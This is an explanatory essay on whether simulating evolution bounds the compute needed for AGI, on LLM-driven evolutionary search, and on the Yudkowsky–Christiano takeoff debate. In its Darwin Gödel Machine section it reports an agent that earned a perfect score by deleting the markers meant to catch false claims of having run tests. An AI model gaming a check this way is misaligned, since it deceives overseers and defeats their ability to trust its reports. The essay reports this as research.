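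A designer could avoid all this by selecting for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests. The tests could be short, because judging an animal's competence probably doesn't require simulating its whole life. Populations could also be much smaller. Cotra (2020) points out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that the number of animals in nature depends on how many the environment can support, not on how many are needed to evolve intelligence efficiently.

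Shulman and Bostrom think these savings could plausibly reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they don't know whether that means 5, 10 or 25. Suppose a designer reduces a population of 10^21 worms to a billion. Each generation would then take a trillionth of the computation. But if progress depends on a rare mutation that occurs once in 10^15 births, the large population would produce it about a million times in every generation, while the small one would take about a million generations to produce it once. The true saving depends on how rare the useful mutations are and whether a designer could find another way to the same result, and nobody knows either of these things about intelligence.

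The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore lacks support for its main premise. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that it might require reducing the computation needed to repeat evolution by as many as thirty orders of magnitude, and they rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

### Cotra's evolution and lifetime anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with enough impact to raise world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. Her report compares six biological anchors, quantities from nature that might indicate how much is needed. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the total computation done by animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

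Cotra bases this anchor on nematodes, tiny worms that are even more numerous than insects. She assumes that about 10^21 creatures of this size were alive at any time, each performing about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that nervous systems have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

This estimate is a total amount of computation, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so either estimate can be converted into the other's units by assuming the computation runs for a year.

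| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Main animals counted | Insects | Nematodes |
| Computation in all brains at one time | 10^25 to 10^35 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP/s |
| Period | 1 billion years | About 10^16 seconds |
| Total computation | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
| Speed needed to finish in one year | 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s |

After the correction, Cotra's estimate is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range. This agreement gives the estimates only limited support, because both studies rely on rough counts of small animals and the top of the range is ten orders of magnitude higher. Cotra says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

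Cotra gives this figure a weight of only 10 per cent, because she expects methods that need less computation to work, and uses it mainly as a high estimate. She thinks there is about a 90 per cent chance that evolution's total computation or less would be enough, even with 2020 algorithms. One reason is the performance of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than all animal brains together perform in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

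The lifetime anchor is far lower than the evolution anchor. It assumes that training a model takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra estimates that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which gives a total of 10^24 FLOP.

Even if the lifetime anchor is right, Cotra expects training to take about a thousand times more computation than it suggests, with a median of 10^27 FLOP. One reason is that babies may be born with an evolved feel for faces, language and physical objects. Another is that models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Cotra gives the anchor a weight of 5 per cent, arguing that if a transformative model needed so little computation,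 some rich company would probably have built one already.

The remaining weight goes mostly to estimates based on neural networks, which assume a model somewhat larger than the brain. Their medians for the computation needed to train it range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The amount depends mainly on how long the model must act before getting feedback on its performance. Predicting the next word gives feedback immediately, but learning to run a company might take months of experience for each piece of feedback.

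### The distance to 10^41

One of the largest published estimates for a real training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, this is 50 seconds of evolution. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger, a gap of about 14 orders of magnitude. If training runs grew fivefold every year, they would close it in

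log(2 × 10^14) / log(5) = about 20 years,

or around 2046. Starting from a model with ten times Grok 4's training would bring that forward by only a year and a half.

Fivefold annual growth would be hard to sustain for twenty years. If a training run like Grok 4's cost $100 million, repeating evolution at the same price per operation would cost 2 × 10^22 dollars, more than 100 million times the world's annual output. Nearly all the growth would have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

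Cotra's own assumptions about these trends, as summarised in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, lead to a later date. Cotra assumes that better algorithms will eventually reduce the computation required by the evolution anchor to a hundred-thousandth, or 10^36 FLOP, and that the price of computing will fall by a factor of a million over 50 years. AlphaStar cost about $1 million, which implies a 2020 price of one dollar per 10^17 FLOP. Even after the million-fold fall in price, 10^36 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion. Cotra caps spending on a single project at 1 per cent of American GDP, which would be just under $900 billion in 2070. On these figures, nobody could afford the evolution anchor's central estimate by then, but the estimate spans many orders of magnitude, and the lower part of that range would become affordable much sooner.

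The largest training runs had reached the lifetime anchor of about 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2021, and Grok 4 later used 500 times as much. Nobody built a generally accepted AGI with 10^24 FLOP, so a human lifetime of computation was evidently not enough with the methods of the time. This is weaker evidence against Cotra's version of the anchor, which centred on 10^27 FLOP.

That version assumed the algorithms of 2020, so later training runs need adjusting for algorithmic progress. If algorithms halve the computing required every two and a half years, in line with Cotra's assumption, Grok 4's run was equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, just past the median. If they cut it to a third every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times the median. Yet world economic growth remains far below 30 per cent. This counts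 against the lifetime anchor, but not decisively, because Cotra allowed for a long tail of higher computing requirements and companies may take years to make full use of a capable model.

The models have still become much more general since passing the anchor, while using a tiny fraction of the computation it would take to repeat evolution.

### Ranking animals by neurons

Christiano has described a ladder of animal brains in which each step uses about ten times as much computation, from insects through small fish, lizards, rats and crows to primates and humans. If AI followed the same ladder, a forecaster could find the animal whose brain matches today's models and count the remaining steps. Approximate neuron counts give the idea some support.

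| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 100,000 |
| Ant | 250,000 |
| Honeybee | Just under 1 million |
| Frog | 16 million |
| Pigeon | 310 million |
| Dog | 2.25 billion |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 250 billion |

Elephants are an obvious problem for using neuron counts to measure intelligence. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but it doesn't write books or build machines. Most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, so one response is to count only neurons in the cortex. That puts people back above elephants, but it means choosing which neurons matter after already knowing which animal is more intelligent. It also doesn't help with animals that have no cortex, such as honeybees, which are known for complex cognition despite having at most a sixteenth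 as many neurons as a frog.

The meaning of "dog-level AI" is also unclear. It might be a network that could control a dog's body as well as a dog's brain does. Such a network might be hopeless at chess, or superhuman at it after the right training, because dogs never evolved to play chess. Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, but it couldn't find food or escape from a cat, as a mouse can. Neuron counts may roughly indicate how much a system can learn, but what it learns depends on its training.

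### Is evolution really an upper limit?

People who would disregard neuron counts sometimes still accept the evolution anchor as an upper bound. They reason that if blind selection produced intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, engineers should need no more. Critics have disputed both the use of such anchors in general and the claim that this one is an upper bound.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, rejected forecasting AGI from biological figures in 2021. He argued that two processes that work differently can reach the same result with very different amounts of any resource, including computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts would be no basis for forecasting AGI. He expected AI to arrive through new methods that would make the biological figures irrelevant, and probably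 sooner than they implied.

His objection is strong against treating 10^41 FLOP as the amount of computation likely to be needed. It doesn't show that computation is unimportant, and language models have improved largely because developers trained them with more of it. The need for new methods also doesn't necessarily mean an earlier date, since nobody can say how long they will take to discover. The objection does little to weaken the anchor as an upper bound, because Cotra expected methods that need less computation.

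An estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution can't serve as an upper bound if it leaves something out. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), the forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that neurons respond to an environment, so a simulation of evolution would have to compute the environment too, just as a Go program needs a board to play on.

The computation needed for that environment depends on how detailed it must be. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres. If the simulation used 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s for surroundings, half of Cotra's figure for brains, every square metre would get 10^10 FLOP/s. A plot ten metres by ten would get 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly the power of a good graphics card, which might be enough for a world like a detailed video game. But if each of the 10^21 worms needed its own surroundings simulated at 10^11 FLOP/s,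 the environment would take 10^32 FLOP/s, ten million times as much as the brains.

Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature and could take much less computation. They also considered putting evolving programs into robots, so that the physics wouldn't have to be simulated. But robots can't operate a billion times faster than animals, and repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

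Luck could raise the computation required much further, and the observation selection effect can hide that luck. If only one planet in a million produced human-level intelligence, engineers would expect to simulate about a million planets, raising the requirement from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Under Hard Intelligence, with one success in 10^1000, no conceivable computer would be enough. The evolution anchor is therefore an upper bound only if evolution wasn't very lucky, a fairly simple environment is enough, and engineers can use the computation as well as natural selection did. The third condition is the most plausible.

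### Mutation by language model

Developers use evolutionary search today, but they start from systems that already contain a great deal of knowledge. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known example, a tool of the same name for discovering algorithms. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to some of the better programs, and the scores help determine which programs go to the models next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model to the source of variation in natural selection, and the evaluator to fitness.

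The most famous result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. This small reduction compounds when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five rounds of splitting require about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

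Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, because additions and moving data also take time. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents an improved version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, but does not report a measured gain in running time.

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and it made one part of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a year later the system had helped to solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had taken two days to find better rules for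 managing a computer's memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own accounts of its product. According to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026.

Outsiders can check the mathematics more easily than the savings. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for a better bound on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. Each version took about five hours to run on one graphics processor. The researchers then confirmed the resulting bound in exact arithmetic, so accepting it doesn't require trusting the language model.

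At five hours per candidate, random mutation would be hopeless. Suppose an improvement requires one particular line of 20 characters, and each character has 100 possible values. Random mutation would need about 10^40 attempts. Natural selection can take fewer attempts if parts of the line are useful on their own, because it can keep each part as it appears. A language model may produce the whole line in a few attempts, because it has learned from human code which lines make sense and what they do. It can also read the problem description and change several parts of a program together.

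In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical and programming problems. Each run had only 100 rounds of search, and the best program was typically four to six generations away from the starting one. By comparison, six generations of random mutation and selection would hardly change an animal species.

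These systems therefore save an enormous amount of computation, and the savings are of the kind that Shulman and Bostrom couldn't quantify. But most of the savings come from knowledge that people had already written down, so they don't show that engineers could use little computation to evolve intelligence from something like a worm's nervous system. With capable language models available, few engineers would have a reason to try.

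Pelleriti and colleagues also found a good deal of waste. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. On the programming problems, two of the four systems often found programs that did better on the public tests but worse on hidden ones. Pelleriti and colleagues cite another study in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones, so the evolutionary part may sometimes contribute less than the language model.

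Open systems can now compete with AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But all such systems need an evaluator, and a good one can be hard to write. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. An evaluator for general intelligence, which has no agreed score, would be far harder to write.

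The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies evolutionary search to AI agents. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead. It keeps a collection of coding agents, each of which can edit its own code to produce a new agent. Less successful agents stay in the collection because a poor design sometimes leads to a good one. Success on a set of real software-repair tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the false claims.

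The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the tools and instructions around a language model but not the model itself. Evolving the model could require a new training run for every candidate. Training a hundred candidates at Grok 4's scale would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is far less than evolution's 10^41 but a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4.

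## Did intelligence jump between apes and humans, and would AI jump too?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago. Humans have since landed on the Moon and chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones, yet a human brain has only about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and its layout is similar. Some writers infer that a modest improvement could also take AI from below human level to far above it in one short step. Estimates for the whole of evolution, like Cotra's, can't test this inference, because it depends on what happened after the two lineages separated.

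Yudkowsky has defended the inference since 2008, when he wrote *Surprised by Brains*. In this dialogue, two observers have watched evolution for billions of years but have never seen an intelligent being. Believer expects the new hominids, who have just acquired language, to design complex machines within centuries. Skeptic replies that evolution takes millions of years to produce such designs and that nothing has ever worked faster. Skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the hominids' genes, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Skeptic extrapolates reasonably from everything that has happened so far and is completely wrong. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that the analogy is superficial and proves nothing about AI. He wanted to stop readers from rejecting a possibility only because it sounds absurd.

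In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to draw more exact conclusions from the fossil record. He put human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzees' but thought this "tells us very little", because most of the difference in intelligence probably lies in the brain's algorithms. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if a larger ape brain had been enough for human intelligence, humans would probably have evolved sooner.

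Yudkowsky treats the growth of the brain as evidence about the value of intelligence. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to, say, the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking had little value, the brain should shrink, just as a household that already has enough light spends less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs. Hominid brains grew instead. He concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that the returns to intelligence were not diminishing sharply.

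The pace of evolution seemed to him to support this. On his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with an ape-sized brain, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. The later step did not take ten times as long as the earlier one. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has measured how much intelligence each step added, and that selection on brains probably intensified along the way. But he argues that population genetics limits how far the returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and when it does spread, it takes about

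2 ln(N) / s generations.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, and takes 875 generations to do so. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.03 per cent has a 0.06 per cent chance and takes about 87,500 generations, or roughly two million years. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, hominid evolution would have almost stopped.

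This limit applies to gains in reproduction, which need not match gains in cognitive ability. If hominids strongly preferred slightly cleverer mates, a tiny cognitive improvement could have greatly increased the number of offspring. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility, under which intelligence itself could still have had diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky also compared human intelligence to icing on a cake that evolution had largely finished by the time of the apes. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to match modern humans. But AI developers have not started by reproducing the abilities of apes. Language models prove theorems, which no ape can do, but are weak at object permanence, which apes manage well. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allowed that engineers might match the performance of *Homo erectus* by a method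 unlike the hominid brain's, and that the remaining distance could then be long. That exception fits today's AI better than his main case does, so the short interval between *Homo erectus* and modern humans is a poor guide to how much work is left.

### How unusual is the human brain?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. In primates, the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to the brain's mass, and humans fit the pattern, with 86 billion neurons in about 1.5 kilograms. Other mammals' brains scale differently. Rodents' neurons, for example, get larger as their brains grow, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. On this account, humans have an unusually large number of neurons, packed in the usual way for a primate.

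Human and ape brains can share a layout and still differ in important ways at a finer scale, just as two identical computers can run very different programs. Researchers also disagree about whether the human prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and abstract thought, is larger than expected for an ape with a brain that size.

The number of neurons alone can't explain why humans have achieved so much more than apes. A rhesus monkey has about 6 billion neurons and a chimpanzee 28 billion, a more than fourfold increase, while the increase from chimpanzee to human is only threefold. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this comparison in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) and notes that the step from monkey to chimpanzee had rather dull results. Perhaps adding neurons matters much more above some threshold. In that case, most hundredfold increases in the size of AI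 models would bring ordinary progress, but the one that crossed the threshold would transform the world. Or perhaps human brains differ from ape brains in design, despite their similar layout, and AI would need an equivalent discovery.

Psychologists disagree about how large the mental difference is between humans and other animals. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) report that many researchers who compare species no longer regard tool use, causal reasoning, planning for the future or even culture as uniquely human, and see animals' problem-solving as continuous with ours. Penn and his co-authors reject this consensus, arguing that other animals notice perceptual similarities but only humans reason about abstract relations, such as the one a key and lock share with a password and account. Lacking that one ability could limit an animal in many areas at once.

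Fossil skulls show steady growth in brain size. These volumes are rough averages.

| Hominid | Years ago | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | 3 million | 450 cm³ |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million | 850 cm³ |
| Late *Homo erectus* | 500,000 | 1,100 cm³ |
| Modern humans | 300,000 to today | 1,350 cm³ |

Brain volume in the human lineage tripled in about three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years. That is an average increase of about 0.0009 per cent per generation, far too small to notice between parents and children. Brain size therefore grew continuously, though quickly by the standards of evolution.

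Hominids made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years while their brains were growing. People with modern-sized brains then lived for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed, and the brain did not grow in the few thousand years between the first farms and the first rockets. Most of the visible jump in achievement therefore came after brains reached modern size, and many researchers attribute it to cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to.

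Comparing humans with chimpanzees also makes the change look more sudden than it was, because every species in between is extinct. *Homo erectus*, one of those species, spread across much of Africa and Asia and made better tools than any living ape, but it never dominated the planet as modern humans do.

Even a continuous change on this scale might be too quick for people to react to. Alexander calculates that if 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years of separate human evolution correspond to about one year. The result depends on the starting point. Counting from the first life, about four billion years ago, gives about six weeks, while counting from the first primates, some 65 million years ago, gives seven and a half years. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and the range of results is too wide for it to serve as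 a forecast.

### Why the chimpanzees fell behind

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which the two men argued about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson accepted that humans had left the other apes far behind. In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, he explained that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way of acquiring the better brains of early humans. This explanation does not carry over easily to technology, because neighbours usually copy a useful invention, which limits how far ahead its inventor can get.

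Hanson saw the same pattern in history. Farming and industry changed the world about as much as anything humans have done, but the first farmers and manufacturers gained less of an advantage over their competitors than the first humans did, because information about their methods leaked.

Hanson also doubted that a few brilliant insights are enough. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

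Yudkowsky replied that people could copy Engelbart's mouse but couldn't install a better cortex. If AIs improved the basic design of their own minds, humans couldn't adopt the improvement and would be in the chimpanzees' position. In his 2013 paper, he agreed with Hanson that those who are behind can catch up by copying the leader's innovations. China's economy was then growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at 3 per cent, because China could import knowledge that richer countries already had. Hominids kept their lead because their innovations were genetic, so other species couldn't copy them.

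The two therefore agreed about apes but disagreed about whether an AI project is more like a species or a firm. So far it is more like a firm. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of tests, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in September 2026, and an open system matched many of AlphaEvolve's results within months. Ideas could leak less often if a company had AI do most of its research and stopped publishing. But even if every idea leaked, that would only keep competitors close together, and AI would still jump if they all learned the same powerful technique in the same month.

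### What evolution was selecting for

In response to the chimpanzee argument, Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, which has little to do with designing technology or passing on knowledge. The jump to humans therefore did not come from millions of years of selection for scientific ability. Small changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both technology and passing on knowledge, but selection would not have favored those changes until circumstances happened to reward them.

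Selection favors an ability even less when its benefits go to the group, because selection acts mainly on individuals. A tribe gains enormously if its members teach one another, but the teacher may gain almost nothing.

Developers, in contrast, try throughout to make AI useful. If a simple change would make a product far better, they have a strong incentive to make it as soon as they can. Christiano concludes that useful but limited systems should appear before extremely powerful ones, and that the usefulness of AI should rise fairly smoothly. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better products every year but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the managers had overlooked something most companies do from the start.

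In a toy model, a creature's power to change the world is its reasoning skill multiplied by its skill at learning from others, and each unit of effort adds one point to either skill. Under evolution, nearly all of the early effort goes into reasoning, and then it switches to learning from others. A developer who wants to maximize the product of the two skills divides the effort equally between them.

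| Effort so far | Evolution | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 99 × 1 = 99 | 50 × 50 = 2,500 |
| 200 units | 99 × 101 = 9,999 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |

Evolution's creature and the developer's end up at almost the same level. At the midpoint, the developer's is already 25 times as useful as evolution's. It then becomes four times more powerful in the second half, while evolution's becomes about a hundred times more powerful. An observer who knew only evolution's route would wrongly conclude that intelligence itself comes in jumps.

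In the model, the developer knows that there are two skills and how to improve each, an advantage that real developers may not have.

### Could developers overlook something simple?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined that assumption in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He separates Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that humans will keep making every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first a probability of about 50 per cent and the second about 30 per cent, though he found both hard to state precisely. A single important oversight would make the second claim false.

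Ngo considered three explanations for why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills. He gave 45 per cent to Christiano's view that evolution selected little for them, 15 per cent to the skills being too complex to evolve without other advanced abilities already in place, and 40 per cent to their being of little use to an animal without better general abilities. In that last case, small gains in memory or attention could suddenly make culture worthwhile. For example, a skill that each learner copies correctly nine times in ten passes through an average chain of about ten learners, but at 95 per cent accuracy the chain averages about 20. A similar threshold could exist in AI even if its developers paid close attention to these skills.

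Ngo also objected directly to the neglect explanation. Language seems hard to evolve because a speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener can't be sure that the speaker is honest. But evolution has overcome that kind of obstacle before, since chimpanzees and other animals help one another, often starting with relatives. Ngo asked why simple cultural skills didn't spread in the same way if they were so valuable.

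On the second claim, Ngo doubted that researchers who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI researchers have also missed large opportunities. The field lost interest in neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple neural networks. Christiano can answer that other fields also overlook good ideas, yet the research group AI Impacts found that abrupt jumps are rare in the history of technology. Ngo replied that AI is different because people design only its outline, and an automatic training process fills in details that nobody fully understands.

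Growth in computing power could also make the progress from a late discovery more abrupt. If an idea makes a small model twice as good but a large model ten times as good, finding it once models are large produces a bigger jump. Ngo thought that insights had once mainly substituted for computing power, which would smooth progress, but that they were increasingly ways to use it.

Developers may know what ability they want but be unable to train for it directly. They often train on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. A valuable ability could then appear as a by-product, as abstract thought did in humans, instead of improving step by step under direct selection.

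Researchers have overlooked at least one simple change that brought a large gain. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised a version of GPT-3's score from 18 to 79 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems. The model already had the ability and needed no retraining. This supports Ngo's claim that powerful improvements can go unnoticed. But models were then too weak for the gain to transform anything, and developers spent the next two years turning the trick into a training method. Christiano's argument allows for oversights of that size, but it would fail if a similar discovery brought a similar gain to a system already close to human level in most areas.

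### The argument in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this question in an online conversation that began with Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but denied that this accounts for the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He argued that natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes, and humans gained many abilities in a short time, so some fairly small change to an ape's brain must improve performance in many areas at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. For example, hominids evolved brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and those brains could later design nuclear reactors.

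This shows that such a change was possible starting from an ape, but not that a similar one is possible starting from a language model, which has a different design and has already learned from what humans wrote after the change.

Yudkowsky also argued that similar technology need not have similar impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech", he said, but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He added that no predecessor of the Wright brothers' aeroplane or Bitcoin had achieved a tenth as much. Christiano replied that he was making a prediction about what AI systems would do, not about the components they would share. He claimed that whatever a world-changing AI can do, an earlier system will have done more slowly or less well. If one system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, another would have been able to do so in a month some years earlier,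 and that slower system would already have changed the world.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AlphaGo was a jump. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano attributed the sudden improvement to a large laboratory entering a field that had belonged mostly to individual programmers. He expected companies to have already found the easy gains in a field where they spend billions, so one project would struggle to leap ahead.

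Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed thresholds. When Christiano wrote that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, Yudkowsky replied that the interval might be a month or even an hour. His model was a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the design produces an enormous change in the outcome. The outcome depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Starting from a million neutrons, a reactor has about 45 left after 10,000 rounds if k is 0.999, but about 22 billion if k is 1.001.

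Reactors also illustrate Christiano's side. If an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, a reactor with k below 1 settles at a neutron level proportional to 1 / (1 − k). The reactor multiplies the source tenfold at k = 0.9, a hundredfold at 0.99 and a thousandfold at 0.999. Observers can therefore see the threshold at k = 1 approaching, and Enrico Fermi correctly calculated in advance when the first reactor would reach it. In AI, human researchers are the outside source. Christiano expected AI to add more and more to their work and to overtake them when it was about as productive as they were. Progress might then double in speed within a year, then six months, then three. The amount of warning depends on how fast k is rising as it approaches 1, and neither man could say how fast that would be.

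Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet that would test their disagreement before AI transformed the world, but mostly failed.

### How have the predictions fared?

The exchange did include a few forecasts that can be checked. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with large gains in programming speed well before any takeoff. That is roughly what happened, although he badly underestimated how much money would be involved. He guessed that the value of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching about $300 million in 2026. Anthropic's models now write most of the company's own code, and by the end of July the company's total revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a source cited by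 Reuters.

Christiano also expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before a takeoff. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because regulation would keep AI from earning enough to justify the money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of it is for AI, but the trend clearly favours Christiano. He did worse on Nvidia, where he thought competitors would erode the company's very high profit margins on chips, as his general view of competition implies. Its quarterly revenue instead doubled again in the year to July 2026.

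Yudkowsky's suggestion that mediocre self-improvement might last only a month also looks doubtful. AI has contributed substantially to AI research for more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain itself. Yudkowsky could reply that today's systems are not the kind that will eventually take off, but that reply becomes less plausible the longer these systems keep contributing to their successors.

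Broad measures of AI capability show fast progress, but no break as sharp as the one he compares with human evolution. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, which compiles the index, found that growth became about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. Extrapolating the earlier trend from that date would now give a score about 17 points too low, a difference as large as the gap between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. The change was in the rate of growth, though, and that rate has been fairly steady since.

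Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness.

These records are consistent, because the average of fifty tests rises steadily when their scores leap from almost nothing to almost full marks at different times. Scores on new tests are also likely to leap, because designers choose tasks that current systems fail. Percentages exaggerate the abruptness, since they barely move while a system is far too weak and then climb quickly through the middle. Measured by the odds of success (the percentage solved divided by the percentage failed), the leap on ARC-AGI-3 was steady exponential growth, about threefold a month from March to July and slightly less from July to September.

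Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and nobody would have chosen this scale in advance. Yudkowsky objects to claims of continuity because people can nearly always find a smooth curve afterwards. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rate of progress is the same throughout, but going from 5 to 15 earns only a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

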